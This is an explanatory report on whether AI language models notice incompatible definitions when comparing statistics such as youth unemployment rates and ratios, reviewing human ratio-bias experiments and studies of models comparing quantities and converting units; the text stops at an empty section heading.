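# Can AI Systems Detect Incompatible Definitions When Comparing Statistics?

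## What makes two statistics comparable

A statistic is a number that describes a group, a place or a process, such as the share of young people out of work or the electricity a country uses in a year. Readers usually see statistics alongside others. An unemployment rate of 15% means little without another country's rate, or last year's, for comparison. Two published figures can both be correct and still not be comparable, because their producers divided by different totals, covered different things, used different units or counted by different rules. A *mismatch* is a difference in definition that makes a direct comparison misleading.

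Statistical offices publish definitions and footnotes so that readers can catch mismatches. People now leave some of that reading to large language models, which can fetch figures from several sources and rank them. A model can fetch two figures correctly and still rank them wrongly if their definitions differ. To judge whether it detected the mismatch, we first need to know what makes two figures comparable.

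### The parts of a statistic

A published figure reflects a count or measurement and decisions about how to express it. Five of those decisions matter most for comparison.

| Part | Definition | How two correct figures can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | The total that divides a count to give a rate or share | Burglaries per 1,000 residents, or per 1,000 homes |
| Boundary | The rule for what a measurement includes, such as which people, places, machines or stages of production | The population of Paris with its suburbs, or without |
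| Unit | The measure that expresses a figure, such as watt-hours, euros, per cent or percentage points | A run of 5 kilometres, or of 3.1 miles |
| Counting rule | The rule that decides whether an event counts, and how many times | Someone who enters hospital twice: one patient, or two admissions |
| Reference period | The time to which a figure refers | Inflation in March, or over the whole year |

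Producers record these choices in *metadata*, the description they publish with a figure. A short definition can cover most of them. In *Youth unemployment rate*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines the rate as the number of unemployed people aged 15 to 24 (a boundary) divided by the youth labour force (the denominator), expressed as a percentage (the unit). People count as unemployed only if they report that they have no work, are available for it and have taken active steps to find it in the last four weeks (the counting rule). The reference period, such as March 2026 or the whole of 2025, is separate from this four-week job-search window and has to be given with each figure.

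Definitions can differ even within a single statistic. *Labour market*, a beginners' page from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, calculates the EU's 2022 unemployment rate by dividing about 13 million unemployed people by a labour force of around 210 million, which gives 6.2%. The page gives the age range as 15 to 74 for the unemployed but 15 to 64 for the labour force. This may be a typing error, and it probably has little effect on the rate, since few people over 64 work or look for work. However, a reader who saw only the 6.2% could not detect the mismatch.

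### Youth unemployment in two regions

Two Eurostat indicators with almost the same name make a good test case. Eurostat's glossary entry *Youth unemployment* (2023) defines the youth unemployment *rate* as the percentage of the youth labour force (young people who are employed or unemployed) that is unemployed. The youth unemployment *ratio* divides the same number of unemployed people by everyone of that age. Eurostat publishes both because many young people study full-time and are not available for work, so only the ratio's denominator includes them.

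Now take two invented regions.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed young people | 60,000 | 45,000 |
| Youth labour force | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Youth population | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| Rate (share of labour force) | 20% | 15% |
| Ratio (share of population) | 8% | 9% |

Suppose a newspaper in A reports 8% and a newspaper in B reports 15%, and both call the figure "youth unemployment". A reader who compares them will conclude that B's problem is nearly twice as bad. Both figures are correct, but A's is the ratio and B's is the rate, and neither definition supports that conclusion when applied to both places. A is clearly worse off by the rate, at 20% against 15%, while B is slightly worse off by the ratio, at 9% against 8%.

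The two like-for-like comparisons disagree because the regions differ in how many young people take part in the labour market at all. The link between the indicators is simple:

ratio = rate × (labour force ÷ population)

In A the labour force is 40% of the youth population, and 20% × 0.40 = 8%. In B it is 60%, and 15% × 0.60 = 9%.

Which region has worse youth unemployment depends on what the asker wants to know. Someone about to leave school and look for a job should care about the rate, since one in five of A's young jobholders and jobseekers has no work. Someone who wants to know what share of all young people is unemployed needs the ratio. Statisticians have tried to build this dependence into the concept of comparison. *Comparability of Statistics* (Hackl, 2011) cites a scheme that treats comparison as a relation among seven things, including the person comparing and their purpose.

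Real figures behave the same way. Trading Economics, a website that republishes official data, gives Romania's unemployment rate for ages 15 to 24 in December 2024 as 23.9% in Trading Economics' *Unemployment Rate*. On another page, Trading Economics' *Youth Unemployment Rate (15-24)*, the Romanian figure for the same month is 6.0%. The second page in fact carries Eurostat's ratio under the name of the rate. There the Netherlands, at 7.2%, looks worse than Romania. Yet the German statistical office, in Destatis' *Europe April 2025*, lists the Netherlands among the three EU countries with the lowest youth unemployment rates, at 8.8%. (The months differ, but a gap of fifteen points is unlikely to have opened in four months.)

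"Youth unemployment" is sometimes also used for a third indicator. The Brussels Times' *Youth unemployment has fallen across the EU* uses the term in its headline, but reports figures for people aged 15 to 29 who are not in employment, education or training. Sweden had the EU's second-highest youth unemployment rate in April 2025, 22.8% according to Destatis, but one of the lowest shares of young people outside both work and education that year, 5.9% according to Eurostat's *Fewer young people not in work or education in 2025* (2026). The two measures differ in age range, denominator and counting rule. A student looking for a weekend job can count as unemployed, but does not add to the other figure because they are in education.

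### Three possible outcomes

Once the definitions are known, a pair of figures falls into one of three groups. Some pairs are comparable as published, such as A's 20% and B's 15% for the same ages and the same month. Others become comparable after conversion or *harmonisation*, which means recalculating or recoding figures so that they follow one definition. A's 8% and B's 15% belong in this second group if the size of A's youth labour force is known. Dividing A's 8% by the labour force's share of the youth population, 0.40, gives 20%, which can be compared with B's 15%.

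The remaining pairs cannot be compared with the information available. Someone who has only A's 8% and B's 15% can tell that A's rate is at least 8%, because the labour force cannot be larger than the population. But A's rate could be 10% or 40%, so they cannot tell which region has the higher rate.

Converting units is usually easy because the factor is fixed. An hour is 3,600 seconds in every country and every year. By contrast, the factor of 0.40 that turned A's ratio into a rate applies only to A in the period in question. Using B's 0.60 instead would give 8% ÷ 0.60 = 13.3%, a believable youth unemployment rate that would wrongly place A below B. This is a *silent error*, a wrong result that looks valid and triggers no warning. Boundaries raise the same difficulty, because converting a city's population to that of the city with its suburbs requires a count of the people in that city's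 own suburbs.

Some units cannot be converted with a fixed factor. Converting euros into dollars requires a date, because exchange rates move daily, and converting a change in percentage points into a percentage change requires the starting level. For example, Eurostat reports that the share of young people in Italy outside work and education fell by 12.4 percentage points, from 25.7% in 2015 to 13.3% in 2025. The same change is a 48% fall relative to the 2015 level.

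How often each outcome occurs varies by field. In *Comparability in the public olfactory record*, Rovai (2026) sorted all 167,331 pairs of 579 chemical analyses in a public database into four levels, each allowing a stronger kind of comparison. Every pair reached the lowest level, which requires only that the two records be about the same sort of thing. About 59% allowed a comparison of orderings. Only two pairs had recorded conditions similar enough to allow a direct comparison of values. The field is far from unemployment statistics, but the same reasoning applies. Comparability is a property of a pair of records and comes in degrees, so checking that each record is complete does not establish it.

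The same study shows that a definition missing from a database's structured fields may still appear in the text. In a second database, none of 355 studies had a structured field for the temperature settings that the comparison needed, but 279 of them described those settings in prose. ReStore's *Making series cross nationally comparable*, teaching material for British social scientists, takes the more pessimistic view that many data are inherently unsuitable for comparison. These views can both be true, because some missing definitions were never written down while others appear elsewhere in the same document.

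### The formal definitions

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* is a dictionary of measurement science that several international scientific and standards bodies maintain jointly. ISO's *Quantities and units*, one of its chapters, defines a "kind of quantity" as an "aspect common to mutually comparable quantities". Diameter, circumference and wavelength, for example, are all of the kind called length. According to an official annotation in JCGM's *kind of quantity*, two quantities of the same kind can be ordered by magnitude, but a length and a mass cannot. A conversion factor is a ratio between two units for quantities of the same kind, so hours can be converted into seconds but not into kilograms.

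Two quantities can share a unit without being the same kind of quantity. Heat capacity and entropy both have the unit joules per kelvin, but metrologists generally treat them as different kinds. Units help even less with shares and rates. A ratio of two counts has no physical dimension, so its value is just a number, though ISO's text adds that such quantities "convey more information than a number". A program that checked only units would find per cent for both youth unemployment indicators and accept the comparison. It would need to use the text around the numbers to tell the indicators apart.

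Being of the same kind isn't enough either. Diameter and circumference are both lengths, but comparing one wheel's diameter with another's circumference can easily give the wrong answer about which wheel is bigger. The vocabulary's text concedes that the division into kinds is "to some extent arbitrary", and its definition is nearly circular because it explains kind by comparability. In *Defining 'kind of quantity'*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Flater objects that the definition misses what metrologists have historically meant by the term. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went out for a vote between April and July 2026, replaces it with an entry for "quantities of the same kind".

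Official statisticians have a definition that is easier to use on social data. SDMX, the international standard for exchanging statistics, defines comparability as the extent to which differences between statistics come from differences between the true values. A's 8% is a ratio and B's 15% is a rate, and the gap between them is 7 points. When both are measured by the ratio, B is only 1 point higher, so the difference in definition produced 6 of the 7 points. When both are measured by the rate, A is 5 points higher, so the difference in definition had shifted the gap by 12 points.

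Inside the EU, comparability is also a professional obligation. Principle 14 of the European Statistics Code of Practice, the quality standard for the EU's statistical offices, requires statistics to be consistent internally and over time, and comparable between regions and countries. Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), a page for the code's anniversary, still refers to the 2017 edition. INSEE's *Principle 14* (2023) describes how the French statistical office meets the requirement, and its practice covers all three outcomes. Besides France's own consumer price index, INSEE produces one to Eurostat's rules, which other countries can use as published. When a change of method breaks a series, INSEE recalculates the older years where it can and documents the break where it cannot. It does not try to merge the number of unemployed people in its labour force survey with the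 number of jobseekers registered with the employment agency, because the two are defined differently. Instead, it analyses the discrepancy and publishes the reasons for it.

### What a chatbot can leave out

These notes help only if readers see them, and many are tiny. In Eurostat's tables, a "d" beside a number means "definition differs, see metadata", and a "b" marks a break in the series, which SDMX's code list describes as a change of content or method since the previous period. ETER, a European database on universities, uses similar flags, and its *Quality Statement* leaves users to decide whether the data still suit their purpose.

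In July 2026 the OECD described how official statistics can lose their context when chatbots report them. Citizens, journalists and policymakers increasingly get these statistics from chatbots instead of from the statistical office's website. The systems that select, interpret and summarise a figure can drop its reference period, a footnote about a revision, or the notes on method that would let a reader judge whether it answers the question. Sometimes they also drop the name of the institution that produced it. The OECD concludes that quality is now a property of the "entire information chain", not just of the data. In *AI threats to official statistics* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users, an American group, similarly complains that chatbots' responses about federal statistics often lack clarifying context.

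The mechanism is plausible, but the OECD cites measurements of related problems. Thelwall and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted research articles thirty times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. Yun and colleagues (2024) measured retrieval accuracy of 90.7% on well-structured policy text and 85.6% on a less structured collection. Neither experiment tested whether a chatbot drops a denominator, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. The OECD writes only that the retraction result "may also apply" to official statistics.

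The word "lost" is also ambiguous. A chatbot may give 8% without a definition because the text it retrieved didn't include one, or because the model left it out. The reader can't tell which happened from the number alone, and supplying models with metadata can fix only the first problem.

### Noticing, naming, repairing and declining

Suppose a chatbot has youth unemployment rates of 8% for region A and 15% for region B, with the definition used for each, and a user asks which region's youth unemployment is worse. Answering well takes up to four abilities, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

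The model has to *detect*, without a hint from the user, that the two figures may not match. It has to *identify* the mismatch correctly, which is that 8% is a share of all young people while 15% is a share of the labour force. It may then be able to *correct* the comparison by finding the size of A's labour force, recalculating A's figure as a share of it (20%), and checking which indicator suits the question. If it can't find the size of A's labour force, it should *decline* to make the comparison and explain what is missing.

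A model can easily have one of these abilities without the others. It may correctly convert a ratio into a rate when a user asks for the conversion, but not when the user asks only who is worse off. It may detect a problem but wrongly attribute it to the reference period, in which case it will look for newer figures and leave the denominators unchanged. It may also recall the difference between a rate and a ratio when asked for the definitions, yet fail to apply it to two numbers on a page. Human readers, who also have trouble with denominators, show similar gaps.

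Declining to compare is the easiest ability to fake, because a model that attached a warning to every pair of statistics would catch every mismatch. It would also raise a *false alarm* whenever the figures were comparable, as with A's 20% and B's 15%, where the user could have had a straight answer.

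## How well people notice mismatched statistics

Whether missing one mismatch in ten is a good result for a model depends on how many a person would miss, and there is no agreed human figure. The closest evidence comes from experiments on the *ratio bias*, people's tendency to judge a chance by the number of winning outcomes and give too little weight to the total. For example, ten winning tickets among a hundred look better to many people than one among ten, although the odds are the same.

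Participants in these experiments see both denominators, whereas a newspaper reader who compares region A's 8% with region B's 15% sees neither. The experiments therefore test whether people use a denominator they are given, which is easier than spotting a mismatch in published figures. People who ignore a visible denominator probably won't look for a missing one, and even those who use it correctly may never think to look.

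### Jelly beans and cancer deaths

The best-known experiment, reported in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (Denes-Raj and Epstein, 1994), offered people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. One bowl had few red beans but a better chance of winning, such as 1 in 10. The other had more red beans but a worse chance, such as 7 in 100. Participants often chose the worse bowl. *Innumeracy and Incentives* (Dale et al., 2007) reports that 61% of them preferred 9 in 100 to 1 in 10, and 40% preferred 7 in 100. With a $1 prize, choosing 9 in 100 over 1 in 10 costs only one cent per draw on average.

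Participants kept picking the 9% bowl over the 10% bowl even when the experimenters told them the probabilities. This makes the experiment hard to use as evidence about detection, because someone who knows that 9% is less than 10% and still picks the 9% bowl has noticed the difference and chosen against it.

An experiment by Yamagishi in 1997 is closer to what readers of statistics do. Participants saw death rates for well-known causes, some per 100 people and some per 10,000, and rated how risky each cause was. *How to Make a Risk Seem Riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) reports that participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100. Those rates are 12.86% and 24.14%, so participants gave the higher rating to a risk about half as large. Ratings were higher when deaths were given per 10,000, whatever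 the underlying rate.

People's existing opinions about cancer may complicate this result. If they mostly rated the disease and paid little attention to the stated rate, even a small effect of the denominator could reverse the order. The result would then show that people barely used the figures, which is a different failure from misreading them.

Bonner and Newell's experiment varied the reference period, giving cancer deaths as either 100 a day or 36,500 a year, which is the same rate. On average, participants judged the yearly version riskier, but about a third judged the daily version riskier.

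### Why people neglect denominators

Epstein explains the bias by proposing that people process information in two ways, through a quick "experiential" system and a slower "rational" one. The experiential system handles counts better than ratios, and small numbers better than large ones. Both tendencies favour the larger bowl when the chance of winning is low, but they favour different bowls when it is high, as with 9 in 10 against 90 in 100, so the bias should disappear.

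The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd trace the bias to *denominator neglect*, the tendency to compare numerators, which stand out, and underweight the totals. In their fuzzy-trace theory, people reason mainly from the gist of information even when they remember the exact figures. Ratios confuse them because the numerator is part of the denominator, just as the patients who survived an operation are also among the patients who had it. The theory also predicts the bias when people compare 9 in 10 with 90 in 100.

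Experiments haven't settled which theory is right. In 1992, Kirkpatrick and Epstein found no clear preference at those high odds. *A methodological approach to ratio bias* (Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi, 2012) repeated the test, and 21 people chose the larger bowl while 3 chose the smaller. But 12 of these 24 had first said they had no preference and chose only because they had to. In a separate group that was offered "no preference" as an answer, 17 of 25 people took it and only 5 chose the larger bowl. The effect is too sensitive to the answer options to decide between the theories.

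Still, Reyna and Brainerd's account is more useful for thinking about mismatches. They argue that people know how ratios work but fail to retrieve that knowledge when a striking number distracts them. That would explain how someone can know the difference between an unemployment rate and an unemployment ratio and still compare one with the other. If the account is right, a short reminder should help people notice the mismatch.

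"Neglect" is too strong as a general description, because people sometimes give the denominator too much weight. In *From group diffusion to ratio bias* (Price and Matthews, 2009), participants thought they were less likely to suffer a harm when more people were exposed to it, even when the researchers stated the probability. People seem to respond to whichever number stands out, which is often but not always the numerator.

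### How large the bias is

The main challenge to the earlier experiments came from the economists Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009). In *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, they argued that these experiments offered trivial prizes, often told participants to follow their gut feeling, and let the experimenter watch them choose. Most also did not measure random error. If the larger bowl is never the better choice, a careless participant who picks it by accident looks biased.

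Their first experiment, with 166 people in Rotterdam, kept the choices anonymous and gave some participants a chance of winning €80. In it, 23% of participants chose a 9 in 100 chance over a 1 in 10 chance, far below the 61% and 54% that Denes-Raj and Epstein had found in two experiments. The chance of winning money made no significant difference. The economists attribute the lower share to anonymity, but they were comparing Dutch volunteers with American participants from fifteen years earlier, so other differences could also explain it.

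The second experiment is better evidence. Each of 78 students in Lyon made 25 choices in random order and then played one of them for real money. In four of the pairs, the larger urn was the better choice. Participants chose the larger urn 7.19% of the time when it was worse, and the smaller urn 9.61% of the time when the smaller urn was worse, so their mistakes did not favour large numbers. The economists concluded that the ratio bias is an artefact of flawed methods.

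Dale and colleagues had also measured errors in both directions and still found a bias toward the larger option. About 41% of choices went wrongly to the larger option and 25% wrongly to the smaller. A recent survey suggests that the error is still common when nothing is at stake. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 2,000 American adults whether they would rather draw from a tray with 1 winning marble in 10 or one with 8 in 100. Zhang and Ma (2026) reused the data in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* and report that 36% chose the larger, worse tray.

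| Experiment | Chose the larger option when it was worse | Chose the smaller option when it was worse |
|---|---|---|
| Denes-Raj and Epstein, 9 in 100 against 1 in 10 | 61% and 54% | Not measured |
| Dale and colleagues | About 41% | 25% |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, Rotterdam, 9 in 100 against 1 in 10 | 23% | Not measured |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, Lyon, various odds | 7% | 10% |
| Toubia and colleagues, 8 in 100 against 1 in 10 | 36% | Not measured |

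The Lyon result shows that some people can compare proportions reliably when they have a reason to. But the participants were engineering and business students, who are probably better with numbers than most newspaper readers. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples*, a study of more than 5,000 people in the Netherlands, found that numeracy predicted performance on denominator neglect even among the highly educated, partly because more numerate people deliberated longer. *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?* (Corser, Voss and Jasper, 2024) also found that numeracy and decision time predicted the ratio bias.

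Unpaid experiments matter more for the reading of statistics, even if economists can reasonably ignore a bias that disappears when people play for money, because nobody pays newspaper readers to compare two unemployment figures correctly. A fair rough estimate of human performance on this task is that a third of adults get a simple comparison wrong. Some of the adults who did so were probably just careless, but their errors still count because people also make careless comparisons outside experiments.

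Wording also has a large effect. In one problem, Passerini and colleagues asked participants to compare a lottery with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning and one with a 10 in 10,000 chance. The original text told participants that although they knew the proportions were identical, they might feel that one lottery was less likely to produce a win. When the researchers deleted that sentence, the share of participants who treated the lotteries as equal rose from 45% to 87%. When they also replaced the question and added a "no preference" option, the share reached 90%.

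This is a serious problem for experiments that ask people to choose between *equal* chances, because the original wording strongly encouraged an irrational answer. We can conclude less from it about people choosing 9 in 100 over 1 in 10, because Passerini and colleagues didn't test unequal chances. Still, it suggests that a test of mismatch detection should let people answer that two figures are equal or can't be compared. Otherwise, a reader who understands the problem has to guess.

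### What teachers tell readers to ask

*Adults' Statistical Literacy* (Gal, 2002), an influential paper in education research, defines statistical literacy as the ability to interpret, critically evaluate and communicate about statistical information. It lists "worry questions" for readers to ask about a statistical claim, including whether a graph is drawn properly and whether anything is missing, such as the base of a percentage change. For region A's 8%, the useful worry question is who the denominator includes.

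Knowing which questions to ask about a statistic isn't enough to evaluate it critically. In a review of research on statistical literacy, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation notes that critical evaluation belongs to both halves of Gal's model, knowledge and *dispositions* (a reader's habits and attitudes). Dispositions matter most for noticing mismatched statistics without being prompted.

The sociologist Joel Best devotes a chapter of *Damned Lies and Statistics* (2001) to comparisons of unlike things. A comparison can fail because a definition changed over time or because two places count differently. Best advises checking that the figures measure the same thing before asking why they differ. The order matters because explaining why youth unemployment is so much worse in one country than in another makes the comparison seem more reliable than it is.

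Milo Schield, an American teacher of statistical literacy, emphasises that people choose how to define the groups and measures behind a number, and that a different choice can change the number or even reverse a comparison. Schield also focuses on how percentages are worded. "The percentage of men who smoke" is easy to confuse with "the percentage of smokers who are men", but the first is a share of all men and the second is a share of all smokers. In a 2002 survey, Schield tested how well students, college teachers and professional data analysts read rates and percentages in tables and graphs. All three groups made many mistakes, so even people who work with data can misread a denominator. The survey asked about the percentages directly, and people who aren't looking for a problem would probably do worse.

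### What teaching changes

Advice on spotting mismatches is much easier to find than trials showing that it works. A good trial would measure how many mismatches people detect before and after a lesson, use new topics in the second test, and include some comparisons without a mismatch.

Research on other statistical skills suggests that training may carry over to new topics. In 1986, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which says that larger samples give more reliable averages. Short training improved their reasoning about everyday problems, including kinds the training examples hadn't covered. But the law of large numbers is a single rule, and statistics can be mismatched in many ways. Someone who has learned to check denominators may still overlook a change in the counting rule.

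The evidence on excessive suspicion is less encouraging, though it comes from teaching people to spot fake news. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed trials of games designed for this purpose and found that players became more likely to call *any* headline false but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A lesson in worry questions could easily have the same effect, which would look like success on a test made up entirely of mismatches.

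In most ratio-bias experiments, the smaller tray is always the better choice, so a person who has learned only to distrust the big tray gets a perfect score. To measure random error, Lefebvre and colleagues included pairs in which the larger urn was better. Those pairs would also expose this shortcut.

### The same tests on language models

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested seven language models on classic reasoning problems from psychology, including some of these tasks. The models often made different mistakes from people, and their answers were inconsistent. Those models are now well out of date, but the results show that a model's errors needn't resemble human ones. A model could therefore pass a test designed around human weaknesses and still fail in ways the test doesn't cover.

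Zhang and Ma made the most direct comparison. They gave six models a written profile of each person in Toubia and colleagues' survey and told the models to answer as that person would. Each model answered the marble question once per profile, without being asked to reason step by step first.

| Respondent | Chose the larger tray, which was worse |
|---|---|
| American adults | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 0% |
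| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% |

Zhang and Ma's summary of these results is misleading. Their main text can be read to mean that none of the six models showed denominator neglect, or that only DeepSeek V4-Flash did. Both readings are wrong about Qwen and Gemma, which chose the worse tray far more often than people did. The confusion seems to arise because the study scored whether each model reproduced the *human* pattern. Gemma nearly always chose the worse tray and gpt-oss almost never did, so both failed to reproduce it.

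The results also don't show that gpt-oss is good with denominators and Gemma is bad. Every profile came with the same question, so a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time has in effect answered one question. Zhang and Ma didn't report a version in which the larger tray was better, so it is unclear whether gpt-oss compared the proportions or just favoured the small tray. Because the models were told to imitate someone, Gemma may have identified the better tray but predicted that people would choose the other one.

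DeepSeek V4-Flash's 43% came closest to the human share, but its answers had almost no correlation with which people chose the larger tray (−0.003, where 1 would be a perfect match). Its answers therefore seem closer to random guessing than to a simulation of human reasoning.

Statistics exams are the other source of evidence. *StatEval* (2025) contains more than 100,000 items, from undergraduate exercises to research-level problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) evaluated 15 models on tests including the 2011 Advanced Placement exam, which American pupils take for college credit, and a standard test of what students learn in a first statistics course. Such exams are good for measuring what a model knows about statistics, but exam questions make it clear that there is something to work out, which users' questions usually don't.

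Yamagishi's risk ratings and Bonner and Newell's comparison of daily and yearly deaths would be cheap to run on current models, but there seem to be no published results for either. There also seems to be no test that gives people and models the same pairs of published figures, some comparable and some not, and counts how often each flags a mismatch without a hint. Any current model can answer the marble question by working out that 8 in 100 is less than 1 in 10, but that doesn't show whether it would check what an 8% in a newspaper is a percentage of.

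## Comparing quantities in different units

A difference in units is the easiest mismatch to repair. If a text says that one plank is 110 cm long and another is 1.2 m long, it gives readers everything they need to convert the first length to 1.1 m and see that the second plank is longer. A model that failed here would be very unlikely to succeed with regions A and B, where a fixed conversion factor isn't enough.

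Success here proves much less, because the question "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" tests correction and not detection.

### How small models compare lengths and weights

The most detailed experiment dates from June 2026. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to compare pairs of lengths or weights. Some pairs used one system of units, and others mixed metric with imperial. The models had to answer immediately with one of the two quantities. They had 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Five were base models, trained only to continue a text, and two had also learned to follow instructions.

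To measure how close a comparison was, the researchers used a *quantity margin*:

margin = log(first number ÷ second number) + log(first unit ÷ second unit)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number part is log(110 ÷ 1.2) = 1.96. A centimetre is a hundredth of a metre, so the unit part is log(0.01) = −2. Adding the two parts gives a margin of −0.04. The minus sign means the second quantity is larger, and the margin is close to zero because the two quantities are nearly equal.

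Accuracy fell as the margin approached zero. The researchers report most detail for Qwen3-4B-Base, the smallest base model:

| How many times larger the larger quantity was | Accuracy when it came first | Accuracy when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.2 to 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 87% | 88% |
| Up to 1.6 | 75% | 79% |

Guessing would give 50%. All seven models showed the same decline and tended to do worse when a question mixed metric and imperial units.

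The decline is odd if the models were converting the units. After conversion, the planks measure 1.1 m and 1.2 m, and even small models can identify the larger number. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that models of this size compared two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy.

### Two cues in place of a conversion

Sasaki and colleagues propose that the models combine two rough cues: which quantity has the larger number, and which has the larger unit. The comparison is easy when one quantity has both, as 53 cm does against 0.047 mm.

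When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the number cue points to 110 cm, which is wrong, and the unit cue points to 1.2 m, which is right. Replacing 110 cm with 130 cm changes neither cue, because 130 is still more than 1.2 and a metre is still longer than a centimetre. But the first length is now the longer one, because 130 cm is 1.3 m. A model that used only which number and which unit was larger would answer both questions the same way and get one of them wrong. The cues always conflict when two lengths in different metric units are nearly equal, because the length in the larger unit must have the smaller number.

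To test the idea, the researchers fitted *surrogates*, simple formulas that each use different information about the question to predict how strongly the model prefers one answer. For metric lengths that differed by a factor of 1.6 or less, a surrogate that used only the direction of the two cues explained 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences. One that used both quantities on a common scale, as if the model had converted them, explained 3.5%. The correct margin explained 2%.

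The case is weaker for quantities that are far apart. Across all metric lengths, the correct margin explained 69% of the variation and the two cues explained 82%. When the researchers allowed for curved relationships between these predictors and the preference, the correct margin explained more than the cues overall, but it still explained the preference poorly when the quantities were nearly equal.

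An intervention inside the model gives some causal evidence. The researchers replaced the parts of its internal activity that tracked the two cues with the corresponding parts from other questions. The model then gave the answer that the new cues predicted in 89% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same procedure with the two converted quantities reached 81%, so the model seems to represent those as well. Sasaki and colleagues accept that rough cues and exact calculation may coexist, which would also explain why accuracy stayed well above chance when the quantities were nearly equal.

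These results apply to answers of a few words. In outputs the researchers examined, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, often converted units explicitly and correctly. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose the second. The researchers published sample outputs but no accuracy rate, though the samples suggest that a model of the same size can convert units when it can write out its reasoning. The cues probably matter most when a model ranks two figures in passing within a longer answer, without writing down the conversion.

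### What models know and what they write

Yuchi and colleagues found a similar gap with notation. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered between 50% and 70% correctly. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell which number was larger more than 93% of the time for every model, so the models contained information that they failed to use in their answers. Training on this type of question raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 94% without this training.

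Written reasoning can also close such gaps. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on facts such as food prices in familiar and unfamiliar units. In countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 for prices per kilogram and 29 for prices per pound, where 100 means no error. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the differences between units for the largest models, but an answer in an unusual currency could cost up to 300% more to produce.

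The newest models with published results on basic number skills are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested them on arithmetic and number formats, but not on units. Setting Gemini 3's reasoning to high raised its accuracy on unusually long numbers from 63% to 85%. On numbers of ordinary length, its accuracy fell from 93% to 86%, and each request used 21 times as much text.

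### Correct answers that a parser rejects

A model can give correct numbers and still score low on such tests. Most of them use a *parser*, a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text, and the parser can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it.

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, published in September, shows how much this can matter. The study used 3,600 short word problems and rewrote their quantities as fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or smaller units. The correct answer stayed the same. Five systems from three model families solved them, with reasoning switched off or set low. (Two were the same Qwen model, compressed to different degrees.)

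The instructions required a number and a unit but did not specify the number's format. The strict parser accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10⁴, the form most textbooks use. Atta-Duncan then audited the rejected answers by converting common notations into a form the parser could read.

| System | Scientific notation, strict score | Scientific notation, audited score | Smaller units, audited score |
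|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.7% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit version | 14.5% | 90.2% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit version | 22.6% | 88.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% | 69.9% |

Mistral Small 4 did better at scientific notation than at units in the audited scores. The strict scores had shown the opposite, with very poor results on scientific notation and much better ones on units. Some of the remaining Qwen errors were answers cut off by the length limit.

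Mistral made real unit errors. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the question asks for the total length in metres. Mistral correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3 metres. Of its 301 errors in this category, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. The parser accepted them without flagging an error, so they were silent errors.

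These results cover only four problem templates, and Mistral's score varied widely between them:

| Template | Mistral Small 4, audited score |
|---|---|
| Adding volumes | 98.0% |
| Subtracting distances | 93.5% |
| Taking a fraction of a container's capacity | 61.0% |
| Multiplying a length by a number of pieces | 44.3% |

The pooled 69.9% therefore depends on the mix of templates. Mistral also wrote far less than the others, typically 11 tokens per unit problem (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 168 or more for the Qwen systems. This is consistent with the idea that models may convert units less accurately when they don't write out the conversion, although the study didn't test this directly.

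One safeguard is to ask the same question in several notations and distrust any answer that changes. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 of the problems. The method flagged 122 of the 1,200 decisions made across all systems and settings, and 121 of those flags were false alarms. Errors were rare in that subset, so the method had few to catch, but a user would soon learn to ignore such a warning.

Other tests mix real errors with formatting problems too. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), models with about 35 billion parameters found the right amounts in company accounts but misplaced the decimal point when converting to units of 10,000 yuan. One gave −1,936.82 where the answer was −19,368.16. The models also failed for a reason unrelated to units, because they added helpful labels that the grading program couldn't read.

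### Correct steps in another unit

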